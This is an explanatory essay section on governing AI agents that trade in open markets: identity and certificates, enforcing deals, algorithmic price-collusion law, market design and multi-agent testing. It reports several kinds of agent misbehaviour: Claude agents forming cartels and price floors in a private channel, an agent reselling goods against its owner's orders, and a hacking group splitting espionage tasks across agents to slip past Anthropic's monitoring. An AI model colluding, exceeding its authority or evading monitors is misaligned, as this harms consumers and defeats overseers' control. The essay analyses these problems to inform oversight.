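In nearly all the experiments described so far, a researcher's program chose the partners, recorded every move and awarded the points. Agents in an open market have no program doing this for them. Somebody has to tell them whom they are dealing with, make them pay what they owe, and step in when their deals hurt people outside the deal. Platforms, courts and regulators do this for human traders, but it is much less clear who will do it for agents.

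### Who the other agent is

A bad reputation hurts an agent only if it has to keep its name. If it can defect and then come back under a new name that others trust just as much, it keeps what it gained and loses no future cooperation.

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, argue that training agents to behave well isn't enough, much as driver training doesn't replace traffic lights. They propose three tools for identifying agents:

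- Identity binding links an agent to the person or company that answers for it, as a number plate links a car to its driver. A trusted intermediary can keep the name private and release it only when somebody needs it, for example to sue.
- A certificate makes a claim about an agent that others can check, such as which tools it can use or how much it may do without human approval.
- An agent ID is a unique identifier for one running copy of an agent. It can carry the agent's certificates and link any helper agents it creates back to it.

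The ID belongs to the running copy because two copies of one model can work for different people and behave differently.

The best argument for these tools is that they let strangers do business. Passengers get into a stranger's car partly because the ride-hailing company has checked the driver's identity. But Chan and colleagues also warn that identity records can leak, that less anonymity can deter whistleblowers, and that attackers can use IDs to find valuable targets. Certificates can mislead too. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often didn't check them, and Edelman found in 2009 that certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones. This is presumably because less trustworthy sites have more reason to seek a certificate that is easy to get.

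Today's protocols mostly solve the simpler problem of getting a message from one agent to another. Google's Agent2Agent protocol carries messages between agents over HTTP, and the Model Context Protocol connects agents to outside tools. Payment networks go a little further. With Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, the shop and the banks can see that an agent, not the cardholder, made a purchase. But a login token for one service doesn't identify the agent to the next service or show which agent created a helper that caused trouble. According to *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for agents, no technical standard covers delegation from start to finish.

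The cryptography for agent IDs already exists, but there is no issuer that everybody trusts, as Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, which Australia's industry department commissioned from the Gradient Institute. They compare this gap to the one Let's Encrypt filled for websites by giving out free, automated security certificates. A commercial platform can issue IDs to its own agents, but it has no incentive to issue them to anyone else's, and people who run agents on their own machines have no issuer at all. Cancelling an ID is also hard, because without a central provider nobody can notify everyone who might check it. IDs that expire quickly reduce this problem but work poorly for long-running agents.

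If nobody links agents to the people who run them, many agents that seem independent may belong to one person. On Moltbook, the social network for agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people, an average of nearly 90 each. An agent with a hundred names can write itself a hundred good reviews, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. In the gossip experiment by Zhu and colleagues, two attackers who praised each other usually earned less than the honest agents, but a hundred attackers might have done better.

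### Who enforces a deal

Suppose a café chain's agent orders 18 crates of coffee from a roaster's agent and pays $3,600 in advance. The record of the deal gives the delivery date as 03-07-2026. Reid and colleagues use a similar record to show how a shared format can fail when the buyer's agent reads the date as 7 March and the supplier's agent reads it as 3 July. Now suppose the roaster's agent has resold the coffee to a higher bidder and uses the ambiguous date as an excuse. Nothing arrives on 7 March, so the café chain has to buy coffee elsewhere for $4,200. It wants its $3,600 back, plus the extra $600.

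If the agents traded on a platform, its terms could have specified how to read dates, and its software could have rejected ambiguous ones. The platform may still be holding the money, or it can reverse the payment, as banks do after fraud. Reid and colleagues suggest that the terms should also name an arbitrator, define what counts as evidence and allow a period for cancelling large orders. The platform can then suspend the roaster, which may lose far more in future sales than it gained from one resale. A platform is also well placed to run the mediators described earlier, which play on behalf of agents that delegate to them.

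However, a platform has interests of its own, such as keeping a large seller happy. It also has no power over firms that don't use it, so if two agents work through different platforms, neither platform can make the other side pay. Chan and colleagues point out that firms will supervise their agents less if refunds let them undo mistakes for free, and they suggest charging firms an insurance premium for the right to reverse a deal.

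A court can order the roaster to pay even if the two firms share no platform. An AI agent isn't a legal entity, so the café chain would sue the roaster, and it would need evidence that the agent acted on the roaster's behalf, which identity binding could supply. Baronchelli quotes the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who wrote that a representative who makes an agreement with authority "bindeth thereby the author", meaning whoever gave that authority. A judge could hear both readings of the date, compare them with earlier orders and award the extra $600.

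The harder case is an agent that exceeds its authority, for instance by reselling promised goods when the roaster had told it never to. *AI Identity* reports that no jurisdiction has a liability framework for autonomous agents, and that the EU's AI Act classifies risks without assigning responsibility in such a case. Existing contract law may still determine who is liable, but courts will have to work out how it applies. Court cases are also slow and expensive. If suing would cost the café chain $5,000 that it can't recover, it won't sue over $4,200, and a roaster that knows this has little reason to fear a lawsuit.

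Agents can avoid the lawyers by using a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that moves money when certain conditions are met. Both agents can read it before they commit. The café chain's agent would pay its $3,600 into the contract. If the carrier's scanner recorded a delivery by midnight on 7 March, the contract would pay the roaster. Otherwise, it would return the money. The roaster would also have to pay in a deposit to cover the extra $600.

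Chan and colleagues expect software of this kind to be more useful for agents in the short term than commitments that rely on threats in the physical world or on social norms. The main limitation is that the program depends on digital information about the world. A scanner can count 18 crates but can't detect whether the coffee in them is stale. The program also can't correct a misunderstanding, so if the café's agent had accepted 3 July by mistake, the contract would still keep the money until July.

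A sensible arrangement would probably combine all three. The contract would hold the money, the platform would decide whether the coffee was stale, and a court would hear appeals when the sums were large enough to justify it.

### Who is responsible when no single agent misbehaved

The roaster's agent broke a promise, so there is somebody to blame. Other losses happen when many agents each do something that looks reasonable. Suppose 50 crawlers each send 100 requests a second to a website that can handle 4,000. Together they send 5,000, and the site goes down. If any one crawler had stayed away, the others would still have sent 4,900, so every operator can truthfully say that the site would have failed without its crawler. Reid and colleagues note that the victims of such harms have no decisive contributor to make a claim against.

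A court or regulator could divide the cost of an outage among the operators in proportion to their crawling speed. If the outage costs the site $10,000, each of 50 equally fast operators pays $200. An operator that had halved its speed would have paid about $101, so this rule gives it a reason to slow down if the extra speed is worth less than $99. But the site has to know who sent the requests, and the crawlers that overloaded SourceHut hid their origin.

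Lawmakers could instead make every principal answer for whatever its agent does. Tech Policy Press' *Governing AI Agents with Democratic Algorithmic Institutions* calls for regulation that holds people accountable both for the aims they give an agent and for how it carries them out. This would give firms a strong reason to supervise their agents. Chan and colleagues propose software that flags risky actions for a person to approve, which would also leave a record of who approved what.

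The objection is that a firm can supervise every bargain and still be unable to foresee the combined effect of thousands of them. Baronchelli describes an experiment in which groups of language-model agents earned rewards for choosing the same name as their partner. Some groups came to favour one name heavily. None of their members showed that preference when tested alone, so a firm that inspected its own agent would have found nothing wrong.

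### Pricing software that never agreed on anything

This problem arises in competition law whenever agents keep prices high without an agreement. The main US federal competition law, the Sherman Act, bans agreements that restrain trade, including price fixing. Two federal appeals courts have applied the act to the same hotel pricing software and reached opposite results.

In 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a case against hotels in Las Vegas. The plaintiffs had dropped their claim that the hotels had an understanding with each other, and argued only that the hotels' separate licences with one software vendor restrained competition. They also didn't allege that the software used one hotel's confidential data to advise another. In July 2026 the Third Circuit allowed a case against casino hotels in Atlantic City to go ahead. Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) attributes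 the difference mainly to what the plaintiffs alleged:

- The software used each hotel's private, current data on prices and occupancy to advise its competitors.
- The hotels accepted about 90 percent of its recommendations, and rates rose together even as occupancy fell.
- Hotels could override a recommendation only in special circumstances, and the software scored them on how often they did.

Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke arrangement, with the software as the hub, the hotels as the spokes, and an understanding among the hotels as the rim. The Third Circuit held that a court could infer such an understanding from these allegations, even though the hotels had started using the software at different times over 14 years. It did not decide whether the allegations were true, and it stressed that pricing algorithms aren't unlawful in themselves.

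The California Legislature's *AB 325*, which took effect on January 1, 2026, bans using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *California’s Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing*, an algorithm is common if it has at least two users and uses competitors' data to set prices or other terms. Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025) reports that lawmakers first wanted to ban algorithms that rely on competitors' private data but dropped that plan.

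New York and Connecticut went further, but only for rental housing. Morrison Foerster's *(Still) All About Algorithms* explains that New York bars landlords from setting rents with algorithms that analyse information from several landlords. Connecticut bans similar software but exempts publicly available data about competitors.

| Law | Markets covered | Does the ban require an agreement? | Can public data about competitors count? |
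| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US federal law | All | Yes | Possibly, but the Third Circuit relied on private data |
| California | All | Yes, or coercion | Yes |
| New York | Rental housing | No, using the software is enough | Yes |
| Connecticut | Rental housing | No, using the software is enough | No |

These laws would miss much of the collusion described earlier. In the study by Fish and colleagues, both sellers used GPT-4 and could see each other's prices, so their agents might count as a common pricing algorithm in California, but a plaintiff would still have to show that the sellers had an agreement. If each seller trained its own agent, as in the study by Calvano and colleagues, there might be no common algorithm. Anthropic's agents, which settled on price floors in a private channel, look more like an ordinary cartel. But a court would still have to decide whether the agents' agreement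 counts as their owners', especially if the owners had forbidden it.

EU law has a similar gap. The EU treaties ban agreements and looser "concerted practices" between firms, but European courts have long allowed each firm to adapt independently to its rivals' prices. Agents that only watch and match each other's prices may therefore escape the ban.

The advantage of New York's approach is that nobody has to prove an agreement. The main objection is that it also bans harmless uses, such as a landlord's software looking up public listings to undercut them. RealPage, which makes rental pricing software, sued New York in November 2025, arguing that the law violates free speech and due process. LexBlog reports that the court paused enforcement in the case, and according to Law360's *RealPage, Inc. v. James*, the state was still asking for a dismissal in March 2026. Skadden's *Algorithmic Pricing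 Decisions Have Favored Defendants* reports that a separate New York law has survived a free-speech challenge. That law requires sellers to disclose when an algorithm sets a price using a customer's personal data, but it doesn't stop sellers from colluding.

The US Justice Department has tried to limit the data the software can use. Wiggin and Dana's *2025 antitrust round up* describes the department's November 2025 settlement with RealPage, which did not admit liability. RealPage may no longer market algorithms that use competitively sensitive data less than a year old or data on active leases, and a court-appointed monitor supervises the company. These limits work against software that pools private data, but they would do little against Calvano's agents, which needed only the prices both sellers had charged in the previous round.

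Marketplaces could act where the law doesn't. Reid and colleagues suggest that marketplaces watch for prices that move together and suspend the agents involved. A marketplace could also require sellers to monitor their agents' written reasoning for plans to collude. This requirement has to bind every seller, because collusion is profitable and few firms would volunteer to report it. But a marketplace that takes a percentage of each sale isn't an ideal enforcer, because it may earn more when prices are high.

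### Who designs the market

Rules that respond to each harm separately may come too late in markets where agents trade faster than people can follow. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes designing the markets themselves. The paper, written mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, uses "sandbox economy" to mean any set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with each other. It classifies these economies by origin (whether somebody designed them or they emerged on their own) and by separateness (how easily events inside affect the human economy, and vice versa).

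| | Open to the human economy | Sealed off from it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emerged on its own | Agents simply join existing markets | Agents trade mostly with each other because dealing with people is impractical |
| Designed | Agents trade with people under rules made for the purpose | A closed market for safe experiments |

Tomašev and colleagues expect the top-left case unless somebody intervenes. They worry that a failure there could spread before anyone can react. In the flash crash of 2010, automated trading helped to briefly wipe roughly $1 trillion off US share prices. Similar crashes could happen in the markets for rents, freight and groceries if agents come to handle them.

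Tomašev and colleagues propose a separate currency for agents. Suppose two assistants want the same hotel room for their users, but only one user cares much about being near the beach. The other user's assistant gives up the room in exchange for some of the currency, which it spends later on a request that matters more to its own user. Regulators could control how people exchange this currency for ordinary money, which would slow the spread of a crash. They also suggest auctions for sharing out resources fairly, and "mission economies", in which market incentives direct agents towards a public goal.

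The strongest objection to separating the agent economy comes from its proponents' own analysis. A completely sealed economy would be useless, because its agents couldn't buy or sell anything people want. And no single party decides how open the economy is. If one firm keeps its agents in a protected market while its rivals' agents trade with everybody, the rivals get the extra business. Separating the agent economy is therefore itself a social dilemma among the firms and governments that would have to agree on it.

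*Governing AI Economic Agency* makes the choice less drastic by dividing the boundary into gates that regulators can control one by one. Each gate covers one kind of economic access and can depend on the agent's properties. For example, an agent might need only an ID to order office supplies but a certificate and human approval to borrow money. Someone still has to run the gates and stop agents from bypassing them.

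### Whether one authority should hold all the powers

Hobbes thought only a single sovereign could end disorder. Baronchelli expects agents to have several sovereigns, with a few large platforms each keeping strict control of their own agents and no one having the authority to resolve disputes between platforms. Baronchelli would rather copy how markets are governed, with separate institutions holding separate powers, and judges any arrangement by whether a person harmed by an outcome that many agents produced together can reach someone with the authority to put it right.

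A shopper who pays too much because sellers' agents match each other's prices would often find no single institution today with the data, impartiality and power to help. The marketplace can see the prices but may profit when they are high. A competition authority has no stake in the prices but may not have the marketplace's data. A court can award damages, but under US federal law the shopper has to show an agreement. Dividing these powers protects people from a single biased authority, but it helps the shopper only if the institutions share information and at least one of them can act when there was no agreement.

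Dividing powers also slows the response to an emergency. Reid and colleagues point out that no single operator can stop a failure that is spreading through several platforms and registries. No standards body has brought the operators together to plan for such a failure. A sovereign could order a halt, but it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it did so and interrupted everyone's business. Stock exchanges already halt trading automatically when prices fall too far, and similar agreed triggers could give platforms some of a sovereign's speed without its other powers.

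### What governments advise

The Australian report is one of the most detailed official publications on agents with different owners, although the government hasn't committed to the report's conclusions. Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations by which rules two agents are certain to share.

1. One organisation runs all the agents and can change or stop any of them.
2. Several organisations share a platform or an agreement. Each controls only its own agents, but common terms bind them all.
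3. The agents meet on the open internet, where no common authority exists.

A firm can move from the first situation to the third without noticing. A customer service agent built to talk to people becomes part of a larger system as soon as a customer sends an agent to talk to it.

Reid and colleagues advise firms to treat every unknown agent on the open internet as a possible attacker, however cooperative it seems. A firm can restrict its own agent to a narrow task with few tools, which is safe but gives up most of what a flexible agent could do. Or it can join voluntary standards for identity and reputation and deal mainly with others that have joined, but most of the infrastructure for these standards is still immature. For now, a firm that deals safely with unknown agents has little room for cooperation based on trust.

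They are equally sceptical that goodwill will limit how much agents use a shared resource. They recommend that the shared platform enforce limits through prices, quotas or rationing, because a firm that tells its agents to use less will quickly lose out to firms that don't. This agrees with the view that cooperation depends on enforceable rules, and it is practical on a platform that can count what each agent uses. The crawlers that overload websites have no such platform to limit them.

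The report mostly identifies gaps in how agents are governed on the open internet. Nobody has the authority to issue and cancel identities for all agents, and firms that discover failures tend not to share what they learn. The report deliberately makes no policy recommendations and leaves the legal questions to lawmakers. Its interviews with companies suggest there is still time to act, because in mid-2026 few organisations were deliberately connecting agents with each other, and most agents that dealt with outsiders had narrow tasks and strict limits.

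Other official guidance concentrates on single agents. Reid and colleagues list Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from January 2026, and a 2026 guide by Australia's signals intelligence agency and its partners in the Five Eyes alliance, which includes the United States. The US has no federal law on AI identity, according to *AI Identity*. A firm that follows all this advice may control its own agent well and still not know how it will behave with other parties' agents.

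### Who tests agents together

Developers publish little about how their models behave in groups. Anderson searched system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's abilities and risks, for tests of several agents together. In August 2026, the only ones Anderson found were Vending-Bench Arena, the simulated vending business in which Claude models formed cartels, and some basic tests of what groups of agents can do in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.

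Testing agents one at a time can miss what they do as a group. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had used Claude for espionage by splitting the work among separate agents. Anthropic's monitoring failed to catch the operation because each task looked harmless on its own. Anderson also cites research by Shen and colleagues, who found that organisations of AI agents often behaved less ethically than the same model working alone.

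Developers could do much more testing on their own, since they can run many copies of their own models. But these tests don't show how an agent treats a rival firm's agents, so Reid and colleagues recommend joint tests in which several firms enter their agents into a shared environment. Several projects are already building suitable environments. A platform could require such tests before admitting an agent, but nobody can require them for agents that meet on the open internet.

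Firms may also hesitate to show competitors how their agents bargain, and an agent that behaves well in a test may behave differently once real money is involved. Test results also go out of date. Reid and colleagues give the example of a booking agent that passes its test in a marketplace with a handful of other agents. Six months later it may be competing with dozens of them for the same few slots, and they will have changed their strategies.
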